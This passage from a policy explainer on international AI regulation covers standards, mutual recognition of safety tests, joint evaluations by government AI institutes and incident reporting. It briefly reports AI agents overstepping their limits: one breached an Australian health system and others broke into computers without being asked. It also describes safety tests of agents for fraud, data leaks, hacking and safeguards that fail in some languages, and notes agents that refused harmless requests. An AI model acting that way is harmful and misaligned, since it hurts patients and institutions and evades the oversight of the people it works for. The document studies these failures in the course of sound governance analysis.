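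Coordination also takes time. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty worked from 2022 to 2024, and a safety standard that took as long to negotiate could be out of date by the time it was agreed. Single governments can move faster. In late September, new Australian laws from 2027 were only a possible route to mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, the government had committed to a reporting duty, independent testing and a regulator.

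An agreement that needs everyone's consent tends to be only as strict as its least willing member will accept. The General Assembly won universal support for its 2024 resolution partly by asking for very little. Jurisdictions that want strict rules might be delayed indefinitely if they had to wait for a consensus.

*The International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle the question. The ministers who wrote its forewords are keener on cooperation. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw calls it essential, but he also warns that global frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. That is a reason to share research and to wait before setting a single global standard.

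The argument for diversity has two big weaknesses, because experiments with rules only teach something if the rules really differ and someone compares the results. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They may be good laws, but comparing them teaches less than comparing three different approaches would.

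The other weakness is that a failed experiment may harm people outside the place that chose to run it. If Colorado's rules on hiring tools turn out to be too weak, they mainly harm job applicants in Colorado, who can vote for something else. When a California law failed to cover an agent that broke into computers overseas, Australians had no vote on that law. Differing rules are therefore much easier to defend for local uses of AI than for training and testing powerful models. Even the benefit of a second safety test depends on cooperation, because a country that finds that a model is dangerous protects others only if it tells them or if the developer fixes the model everywhere.

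### When strict rules spread

Strict rules in one jurisdiction can sometimes protect people far outside its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on global companies. A company will follow a strict rule everywhere if the jurisdiction's market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it would cost more than complying worldwide.

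Whether a strict AI rule spreads to other countries depends mostly on which part of the product it affects. If training a second model costs $100 million and a safer training method adds $5 million, a sensible company won't train an unsafe model just for the lenient countries. Strict rules on training and on security inside the lab should therefore spread fairly well. Rules on notices, age checks and content filters should spread less well, because a company can switch these features on or off according to the user's location.

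Published documents also reach other countries, since an Australian official can read a safety plan that California required a company to publish. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law matters for AI governance around the world. But a confidential incident report to California's emergency office does not help a hospital in Sydney unless someone passes it on. The problem that the Medicare case exposed is therefore the one that markets with strict rules are least likely to fix.

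Strict laws can also get too much credit for companies' safety practices. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, before California's law took effect. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged them, but the law partly required what companies were already doing.

A law's effect also depends on enforcement. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, and may have broken California's law. If the group is right, the law hasn't reliably changed practice even in OpenAI's home state, and there is little reason to expect it to do so abroad.

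OpenAI's position on regulation has changed, but an accident seems to have done more than the law to change it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed California's law, then asked the state to toughen it after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be sincere, and a duty that also binds their competitors disadvantages them less than disclosing incidents on their own.

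### Which gaps come from difference?

The effect of differing rules can be separated from the effect of missing ones by imagining that every country had copied Japan's AI law, which has no penalties. AI rules would be almost uniform, but the Medicare breach would still have happened, OpenAI would have been just as free to wait, and Australian prosecutors would have had the same trouble finding an offence. Uber would have had no reason to leave San Francisco, but only because it could have tested its cars there without a permit.

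The absence of rules currently matters more for safety than the differences between them. If every country required developers to report serious incidents quickly, but each used its own form and deadline, companies would complain about the paperwork, with some justification, and a few reports might be late or inconsistent. But Australia would still probably have heard about the breach sooner than it did.

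Arbitrage is the main exception, since it can't happen unless rules differ. Evidence from banking suggests it is a real danger when the lenient country is also an attractive place to do business. That makes a gap between the United States and China, or between two American states, more worrying than a small country's lack of an AI law. Differences also matter when one regulator holds a test result or an incident report that another needs but can't get or use. This problem will grow as more countries adopt reporting duties, because until now there have been few reports to share.

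## How can technical standards make different laws compatible?

Governments can cut duplicate compliance work without rewriting their laws if they accept the same technical standards. A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way to do something, such as test a phone charger or record what an AI system does. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

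### One standard, several laws

In the ideal case, the process has four steps:

1. A legislature sets an aim. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the maker of a hiring tool to have a quality management system, but leaves most of the detail open.
2. A standards body works out how to meet the aim and publishes the answer.
3. Regulators in several jurisdictions agree that a company following the standard has met their own law on that point.
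4. The company does the work once and shows each regulator the same records.

Step 3 is the hard one because AI laws differ in how much credit they give a company for following a standard. Regulators have plenty of standards to choose from, as Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards.

| Law | Standards it recognises | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
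| EU AI Act | European standards that the Commission has approved | A presumption that it complies on the points covered |
| Texas's 2025 AI law | A risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework | A defence for violations it discovers through internal review |
| California's frontier AI law | National and international standards in general | No defence, but large developers must explain how they use standards |
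| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (repealed) | NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A defence, if it also found and fixed the violation |

In the earlier cost model, a company that starts from scratch in each of eight equally demanding jurisdictions pays $800,000. If a standard covers 60% of the work under each law and all eight regulators accept it, the company pays $380,000. If only the first regulator and three others accept it, the company pays $620,000. Even a standard that covers most of the work therefore saves much less when few regulators accept it.

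### What the ISO/IEC standards contain

ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They publish AI standards through a joint committee, and two of these standards come up most often in debates about how to make different laws compatible.

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is mostly a list of definitions for over 100 terms. It also describes the stages of an AI system's life and names the roles people play in it, such as provider and customer. It sets no requirements, so companies can't be certified against it. Even its vocabulary isn't universal. It defines an AI system partly by the "human-defined objectives" the system is given, a phrase missing from the AI Act's definition, which follows the OECD's.

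ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, which cover areas such as data quality, event logs, information for users and dealings with suppliers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

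That certificate covers the organisation's management, not its products. An organisation can also leave out controls if it justifies doing so in writing. Two certified companies may therefore have different controls, and neither certificate shows that a particular hiring tool is accurate or fair.

### The European standards

Since 1985, the EU has generally limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission requests the standards, sends observers to the meetings and reviews the results. If it approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

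A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means it no longer has to prove from scratch that its method satisfies the law. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and a regulator can still show that the company broke the law. A company can also use another method, but it has to justify it.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A company that makes a hiring tool can start using the standard now, although the company's duties under Article 17 do not begin until December 2027.

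The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Reusing the standard would have been simpler, and JTC 21's official scope includes considering the adoption of international standards, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. CEN and CENELEC had already adopted another one, ISO/IEC 22989.

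The two definitions of risk show what the Commission meant. 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected disabled applicants and none of them found out, the company might rate this as a small risk to its business, but under the Act it would be a serious risk to the applicants. The gap is narrower than "foundational" suggests, because 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. A certified company could probably reuse much of its document control and internal auditing, but it would have to check the rest against EN 18286.

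Colorado's 2024 law would have accepted the ISO standard that the European Commission turned down. If Colorado had kept the law, certification to that standard would have helped a company there but would not have given it a presumption of conformity with EU law.

Other parts of the European work are closer to ISO's. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls the quality management standard "home-grown" but also describes a joint European and ISO/IEC draft on logging, numbered 24970. A shared method for logging may be easier to agree on because the engineering problem is much the same everywhere.

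Most of the other standards are late. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2026. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the committee had finished a draft on risk management by December 2025. The German standards body DIN (2026) was still collecting public comments on that draft until 11 November 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development, but many of the published ones are reports or general standards that give no presumption of conformity under the Act.

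The delay left companies with a legal aim but no agreed way to meet it, and contributed to the European Union's decision to postpone the high-risk rules. The law that postponed them acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### What the WTO requires

Governments also have an older legal duty to use common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, covers mandatory rules about product characteristics. Under Article 2.4, governments must base such rules on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. Under Article 2.5, a rule that pursues such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

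Governments have won WTO cases against rules that were not based on international standards. The EU used to allow only one European species to be sold in tins as "sardines", although an international food standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier, such as their place of origin. Peru, which exported a Pacific species, complained. In 2002 the WTO ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the international standard, and the EU changed it.

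An AI case would be harder to win. The agreement covers goods, so it fits AI inside a car or a medical scanner better than an online chatbot, which probably counts as a service. The WTO's services agreement covers standards in much less detail. But the EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act as a possible technical barrier to trade in 2021, which suggests it thought the goods agreement covered at least part of the Act.

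The exception for inappropriate standards also gives governments plenty of room to depart from international standards. If another government complained that the EU had ignored ISO/IEC 42001, the EU could reply that the standard wasn't designed to protect the people whom the Act protects. CEN and CENELEC could make the same argument, since the agreement's code of practice for voluntary standards has a similar exception. Even if the EU lost, enforcement would be uncertain because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in 2019.

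Still, the WTO's rules are directly relevant to the UN's argument for inclusion. In 2000, a WTO committee agreed that bodies writing international standards should be open to all WTO members and help developing countries take part. JTC 21 is a European committee, so its standards don't qualify as international, and other governments have no duty under WTO rules to use them. If the EU wants other countries to base laws on its methods, it has a reason to bring them to ISO and IEC.

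### Matching requirements item by item

Where laws accept different standards, a company can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. The company can then reuse its evidence for requirements that closely match and see which unmatched ones still need work.

Infosys tried and failed to automate this matching. According to the United Nations transcript, the company's Syed Ahmed concluded that a general AI model can quickly produce a high-level first draft, but that useful matching has to go "2, 3 steps down", to individual controls.

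Ahmed's example, that "transparency" means explainability in an ISO standard but logs in the AI Act, doesn't quite fit the texts. He didn't specify which standard he meant, but ISO/IEC 22989 defines the two terms separately. In that standard, explainability means that a system can express the main factors behind its results in a way people understand, while transparency means that the right people can get appropriate information about the system. This definition of transparency is fairly close to Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires instructions for use and a system clear enough for its users to interpret the output. The duty to keep logs is in Article 12, under "record-keeping", although the instructions must also explain how to use the logs where relevant.

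Ahmed's broader point is sound, because the AI Act also uses "transparency" for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Software that matched words might pair the ISO definition with that duty and miss the logging control in ISO/IEC 42001, which corresponds to an article without "transparency" in its title. Comparing the controls themselves is more useful. The last column is an interpretation.

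| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Can a company reuse the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | The organisation decides when to log, but must do so at least while the system is in use | Article 12: the system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Yes, if the logs contain the events that the Act requires |
| Inform users | The organisation decides what information users need | Article 13: a list of contents, including accuracy and known risks | Mostly, after filling gaps in the list |
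| Assess risks to people | The organisation assesses effects on individuals and society | Article 9: the provider must also reduce risks until what remains is acceptable | The assessment, but not the judgment of what is acceptable |

A crosswalk has no legal force of its own, so a company may be confident that its ISO logs satisfy Article 12 and a regulator can still disagree. Crosswalks also need updating whenever either text changes, which is especially inconvenient when one of them is still a draft.

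Japan's comparison of the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct with ASEAN's framework has gone better, with far more common points than gaps. Yoichi Iida attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences and said Japanese officials were working particularly closely with Singapore. He suggested comparing other pairs of frameworks in the same way.

Iida gave no counts, and because the G7 code is voluntary, a loose match has little consequence for a company. The results would be more informative if the officials published the table and a regulator agreed to accept evidence based on it. Even if a gap has a cultural explanation, such as disagreement between two countries about what content is offensive, a company still has to run two sets of tests.

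### Maps and anchors

Comparing frameworks in pairs soon becomes unmanageable. Eight frameworks need 28 separate crosswalks, but only seven if everyone matches their own framework to a single common one. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, develops a similar idea with three tools:

- The Stack sorts documents by how abstract they are, from international declarations at the top to industry standards at the bottom.
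- The Map plots those layers against topics such as safety and transparency. A topic with many laws but few standards would stand out.
- Anchors and Hooks shows which documents build on others. An anchor is a foundational document, and a hook connects it to another topic or layer.

The tools help officials decide where to write a standard or a crosswalk. They don't show whether two requirements match, so they can't replace the slower work Ahmed described. Microsoft would benefit from less duplicate compliance work, though so would small companies.

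Comparing two countries' frameworks through a common anchor can overstate how much they overlap. If each framework matches 80% of the anchor's requirements, the two may share only 60% of those requirements, because each could be missing a different 20%. A company that assumed an 80% match between the two countries could miss a quarter of the requirements it thought it had covered.

The experts who discussed these tools in April 2026 were optimistic about anchors, but warned that naming too many would make them useless. According to Tanner and colleagues, they suggested matching a national framework to NIST's, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001, to show companies that complying with one "largely satisfies the others". That may be true of voluntary frameworks, but the Commission's verdict on the ISO/IEC standard is a reason not to assume it is true of laws.

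One participant also said that interoperability is the right aim for data formats and definitions, but that the aim for laws should be compatibility, which lets countries keep their policy differences. If the aim for laws is interoperability, governments may present a contested political choice as a technical necessity.

### Labels that travel with an AI system

In a more ambitious proposal, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that every AI system carry a standard "nutrition label", a file that regulators' software could read in any country. Each country's laws would set the limits on what is acceptable, and its regulators would use the facts on the label to apply them.

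The label would cover bias, energy use and data. Developers would report at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups. They would also report the energy used to run the system under standard conditions and the energy used in the final training run, and summarise where the data came from and any restrictions on its use. The file would have a version number so that its format could change as AI develops.

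Wasi and colleagues base their proposal for AI labels on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. This list spread without a treaty because, after a 2021 executive order, the US government asked for it when buying software. The best part of the proposal is that a few large public buyers could make AI labels common without waiting for every legislature to agree.

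The other precedent that Wasi and colleagues cite is weaker. They credit much of the success of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to the information security standard ISO 27001. But that standard is over a decade older than the GDPR and mainly helps with the law's security requirements, not with questions such as whether a company may collect the data at all. They acknowledge another limit: ISO 27001 covers a company's procedures, whereas an AI label has to describe how a product behaves. That behaviour can change with a new prompt or a new use.

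Bias would be especially hard to put on a label. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool recommends exactly those 75. Equalized odds, one measure the proposal mentions, compares error rates between groups. The tool makes no errors for either group, so it scores perfectly. Disparate impact, another measure, compares how often the tool recommends each group. The rate for women is half the rate for men, well below the 80% that American employers have long used as a rule of thumb.

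Both numbers are correct, but a developer that could choose its measure would prefer the first. Labels that used different measures also wouldn't be comparable. The format should therefore require every developer to report the same measures, at least for the same kind of use. Such a label would reduce the work of reporting, but an employer or regulator would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters.

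The proposed core measures also leave out much of what frontier AI laws cover, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. And regulators would need to trust the test results, which depends on who ran the tests and whether other countries recognise the results.

### Can standards keep up with AI?

The AI Act's first harmonised standard gained legal effect 41 months after the Commission's original request in May 2023. At the time of the request, few people were planning for AI agents that could break into a government health portal without being asked. A standard with detailed tests for 2023 models would already be of little use.

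Standards for procedures last longer than standards for specific tests. A rule that a company must test each new version and record its failures makes sense for almost any model, which is one reason to start with quality management. But such a standard does little to show whether a given model is safe. A sensible compromise is to put the procedures in a standard that changes slowly and the tests in short documents that experts can revise every few months.

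Standards bodies can also work faster by skipping steps. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the two bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the earlier public consultation goes well. The committee then saves the comments from that consultation for the next version, so a known flaw may stay in the standard until then. If the standards still don't arrive or aren't good enough, the Commission can issue guidance or write its own specifications.

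Private companies develop standards even faster. The Model Context Protocol, for example, gives AI agents a common way to use outside tools. But some participants in the April 2026 discussion complained that fast-moving private standards are opaque. A company that controls a standard can also change it to suit its own products.

### Who writes the standards?

Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, and they have a strong interest in the result. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argued that these companies dominate the European AI committee. By the group's count, 78 of the committee's 143 members, or 55%, represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

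The Commission disputes this, citing a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ because the membership changed, because not everyone answered the survey, or because one count classed some people as consultants and the other classed them as independent experts. Outsiders can't easily check, since the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each member.

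The Commission also argues that companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret. The EU does provide some balance by funding other groups' work on all kinds of standards, including average yearly grants of €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. A small business organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management.

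The EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about the process. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). But she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

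None of this helps a regulator in Nairobi or a software firm in Lima. Participants in the April discussion worried that the EU's standards could become the world's default through a process that outsiders can barely influence. ISO is more open to other countries because each participating national body has one vote, but a vote is of limited use to a body that can't afford to send anyone to the drafting meetings. Paying for experts from poorer countries to take part would do more for inclusion than another declaration. Making standards free to read would also help. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft risk management standard. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, but the ruling doesn't cover drafts.

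### Disagreements about values

Standards committees are poorly suited to settling political disputes. In the hiring example, engineers can calculate both measures of fairness, but they can't use their expertise to decide how to weigh equal error rates against equal chances of selection. Similarly, for China's rules on political content, a shared measure of how much banned content a filter catches wouldn't settle what to ban.

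The experts disagreed in April 2026 about whether standards should include human rights requirements. One argued that standards are accepted across borders because they aren't political, and that adding human rights would damage this consensus. Others replied that standards writers still have to consider human rights and constitutional law. The second view seems more realistic for AI, because a committee that picks a measure of bias is making a choice about rights, even if it doesn't intend to.

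The EU puts its standards under political oversight. The Commission checks that they don't reinterpret the law, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one that doesn't meet the law's requirements. No equivalent parliament oversees international standards. ISO committees can partly avoid this problem by standardising measurements and leaving the limits to national law, but they will often still have to choose which measurements to include.

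## How can test results and incident reports count across borders?

A standard can specify how a laboratory should test an AI system, but a regulator in another country must still decide whether to trust the result. The co-chair from Costa Rica raised this problem at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026. According to the UN transcript, she said the world doesn't need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented".

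### From a laboratory to a foreign regulator

Suppose a laboratory in country A tests an AI agent that handles emails and payments for a bank. It gives the agent 156 tasks, some of them fraudulent, and reports that the agent behaved safely in 90% of them. The bank also operates in country B, whose regulator wants to rely on this result instead of repeating the test. The regulator needs six things from A.

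| What B needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The definition of the risk | A passes an agent that starts a fraudulent transfer and then stops to ask a question, while B would fail it |
| The test method | Other tasks, settings or graders would have produced a different score |
| The tester's competence | The laboratory made mistakes, or depends on the developer for money |
| The model version | The bank uses a newer model, or the same one with different tools |
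| The languages covered | The agent refuses a request in English but carries it out in Kiswahili |
| Access to the record | B can't check any of the above |

Even experts who want to agree have trouble with definitions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint test by nine government bodies. The testers found it hard to classify some tasks, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

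Even if A sends everything on the list, 156 tasks are too few for a precise result. If they are a random sample of the tasks the agent will meet, a score of 90% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 85% to 95%. If B's limit is 92%, B needs a bigger test.

Mutual recognition agreements provide most of the things on this list for other products. In a typical agreement on radio equipment, the two governments name the legal requirements it covers, which settles the definitions and usually the test methods. Country A's government then designates laboratories that can test against country B's rules, often after an accreditation body has inspected them. The test report identifies the product by its model number, and the manufacturer must make every unit match the one that passed. B can ask for the file and challenge a laboratory that does poor work.

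The model version is much harder to identify for AI than for a radio. A radio leaves the factory in its final form, but a developer can update an AI model every week, and the bank can change the agent's instructions or tools while the model stays the same. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, said in Geneva that agents receive instructions while running and can have different tools, data and guardrails, so regulators also need evidence from real use.

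An agreement on AI would need a rule for which changes to a system cancel its test result, because laboratories would never finish testing if every update did, and certificates would soon be out of date if none did. A sensible compromise would be to run a short set of tests after every update and a full assessment after major changes.

Competence is also harder to certify while test methods are still changing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe AEF-1, one attempt at a standard setting minimum conditions for outside evaluators. An evaluator should be able to put any question to the model, have enough time and computing power, and control its own methods and how it presents the results. These conditions make an evaluation more credible, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still choose a bad test.

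### Joint testing by governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

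The network has published three joint exercises:

| Date | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, using two testing platforms | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language tests |
| July 2025 | Whether agents commit fraud or leak data in nine languages, and how well they hack | Singapore (fraud and leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |

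The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its 2024 pilot on two platforms, partly to learn how to make testing software more compatible. The later exercises focused more on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes separate analyses for languages such as Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay.

The July 2025 exercise is the best guide to whether one country should trust another's test results. For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes translated the tasks into eight languages. Singapore ran two models on them with simulated tools, so that mistakes wouldn't cause harm outside the test. Two other AI models and people who knew the languages then graded the results.

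Seah and colleagues report that the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request, so a failed task doesn't necessarily mean the agent was dangerous. The disagreement between AI graders and people matters more for regulators. Depending on the language, the better AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

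Suppose an AI grader passes an agent on 60% of its tasks, and people would disagree with the grader on 36% of the tasks. The agent's true pass rate could be anywhere from 24%, if people would have failed it on every disputed task, to 96%, if they would have passed it on all of them. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, so the true rate is probably below 60%, but a regulator could not tell how far below.

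The results on hacking are more encouraging. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two sets of tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of task set had the largest effect on success, while changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Two laboratories that use the same tasks may therefore get similar results even if some of their settings differ.

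Results also depend on how many times a test is run. On the easier set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 45 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. A laboratory that tried each task once could easily have missed some that the model was able to solve. The institutes ran the fraud and leak tests only once for each model and language.

No regulator could have used these results to approve a product. The institutes wanted to improve their methods, and their report identifies the models only by letter.

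*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from the NAAIMES network of institutes, advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, grade every model by the same criteria, and check automated grades against human ones. Evaluators can also vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards against attack, and it mostly leaves agents to other publications. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

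The institutes have made less progress on access to test records. By February 2026 they had agreed that other evaluators should in principle be able to repeat a test, but had not agreed on what to keep secret or how flexible a report template should be, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since proposed sharing as much as possible while withholding details that could help attackers, such as test data on biological weapons. This is reasonable, but it means whoever runs a test has the best reasons for secrecy about the dangers that others most need to check. Governments would need a confidential channel to share those results.

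The network's members also have unequal roles. Adan and colleagues coded each member's part in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya moved from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income can't fully explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. But a country that only writes and grades tasks can't repeat a test if it doubts the result. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

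Participation by leading countries has also weakened. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, though the testers used American software for some of the hacking tasks. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after that one.

### What 56 companies signed

The G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, relies on companies to describe their own safety practices. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. In principle, regulators anywhere can compare companies without sending their own questionnaires. Japan's delegate in Geneva said about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the principles behind the process.

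France's delegate told the same meeting that 56 companies had "signed up to the principles" of the Hiroshima process. The French government's press file, Direction générale des Entreprises' *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), also says the process commits AI companies to common principles. But the companies seem to have pledged something narrower. The OECD (2026) lists about the same number of organisations that pledged to complete a report under version 2.0 of the framework, which it launched on 28 May. Promising to answer questions about a code is weaker than promising to follow it, because a company could keep its pledge by truthfully reporting that it does very little.

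Many pledgers haven't reported yet. By 30 November 2026, about 20 of them had published a new report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Mistral AI had not, nor had Amazon, which reported in 2025. The OECD had published 60 reports in all, 35 of them since the start of October. That is up from the 19 organisations in the first round, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The reports come from organisations in 11 countries, which don't include China or any country in Africa or Latin America.

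Version 2.0 has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. This should make comparisons more sensible, since the organisations reporting range from OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea. Perset and Fialho Esposito have already reviewed 20 early reports for the OECD to compare how organisations identify and manage risks.

The main objection to Hiroshima reports is that nobody verifies them. The OECD says it does not review or screen them before publication, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code or any other framework. Organisations only have to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A regulator in country B therefore has little reason to accept a Hiroshima report in place of an independent test.

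Defenders can reply that a public claim is easier to check than a private one. A watchdog can compare a company's answers with its conduct and with its previous report, much as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety commitments. Outsiders can check whether a company labels AI-generated images, for example, but only someone with access could check claims about security inside the laboratory.

Access may not be enough either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results now that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. The G7 digital ministers said in May 2026 they would start discussions that include the OECD and members of the measurement network. It would help if these discussions led the institutes to check a sample of the companies' claims.

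### Sharing incident reports

Governments have made even less progress on sharing news of failures. In Geneva, the adviser from the United Arab Emirates said there was no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents and "no guaranteed path" for a lesson from one country to reach regulators in another. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach from an email sent by OpenAI. The adviser also said there was no legal duty to report. The EU and California do have such duties, but these only require a company to tell its own regulator, so there is still no guaranteed path between countries.

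Latvia's delegate said that developers collecting text for an open model of European languages had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. They had no channel for warning other developers who might be training on the same material.

A shared system could work like this:

1. A company files one core report, which says what happened, when, which model version was involved and whether the danger continues.
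2. Each regulator adds only the questions that its own law requires.
3. The regulator that receives the report alerts any other country whose people or systems may be at risk.
4. Regulators add what they learn later, so that everyone can see the cause and the fix.

The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in 2025. Alerting other countries is harder than standardizing the format because companies report security flaws in confidence. California's law, for example, lets officials pass incident reports to state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. Lu suggested that trusted bodies such as the safety institutes could combine evidence from several countries while keeping the details confidential. That would reveal trends, but it wouldn't give a hospital with a vulnerable server the specific, same-day warning it needs.

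Incident reports could also show regulators which safety tests to trust. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the Geneva meeting that weather services can check each forecast against what happened. AI regulators can rarely check test results that way. If an agent passed a fraud test in country A and then appeared in a series of fraud reports from country B, both countries would learn that the test was missing something.

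Comparing incidents across borders requires reports from the people harmed as well as from companies. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in Geneva that incident reports should include victims and record their demographics. Otherwise, regulators might not notice that a failure mainly affects one group. This information is sensitive, which is another reason for countries to agree on who can see it.

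### Linking regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a limited number of users and for a limited time. Gill proposed connecting different countries' sandboxes so that they could run joint pilots and share evidence. He described this as a possible pathway, not a recommendation, and gave no example of countries that had done it for AI.

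Two regulators assessing a hiring tool might agree on a test plan, supervise a trial with applicants in each country and exchange the records. This would solve several problems with relying on a foreign laboratory, because each regulator's officials could see the tool working in their own language and question the developer directly. Latvia already supports sandboxes for testing high-risk AI before full deployment, so some governments have the necessary experience.

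But linked sandboxes would be hard to expand. Each trial takes up officials' time in every country involved, and governments without a sandbox can't join. Joining a sandbox is also voluntary for companies, so the most careless ones are likely to stay away. A good result with a few hundred supervised users might not hold for millions of unsupervised ones, particularly if the developer updates the model after the trial. Sandboxes are therefore better for working out how two sets of rules fit together than for approving large numbers of products.

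### Marks on AI-generated content

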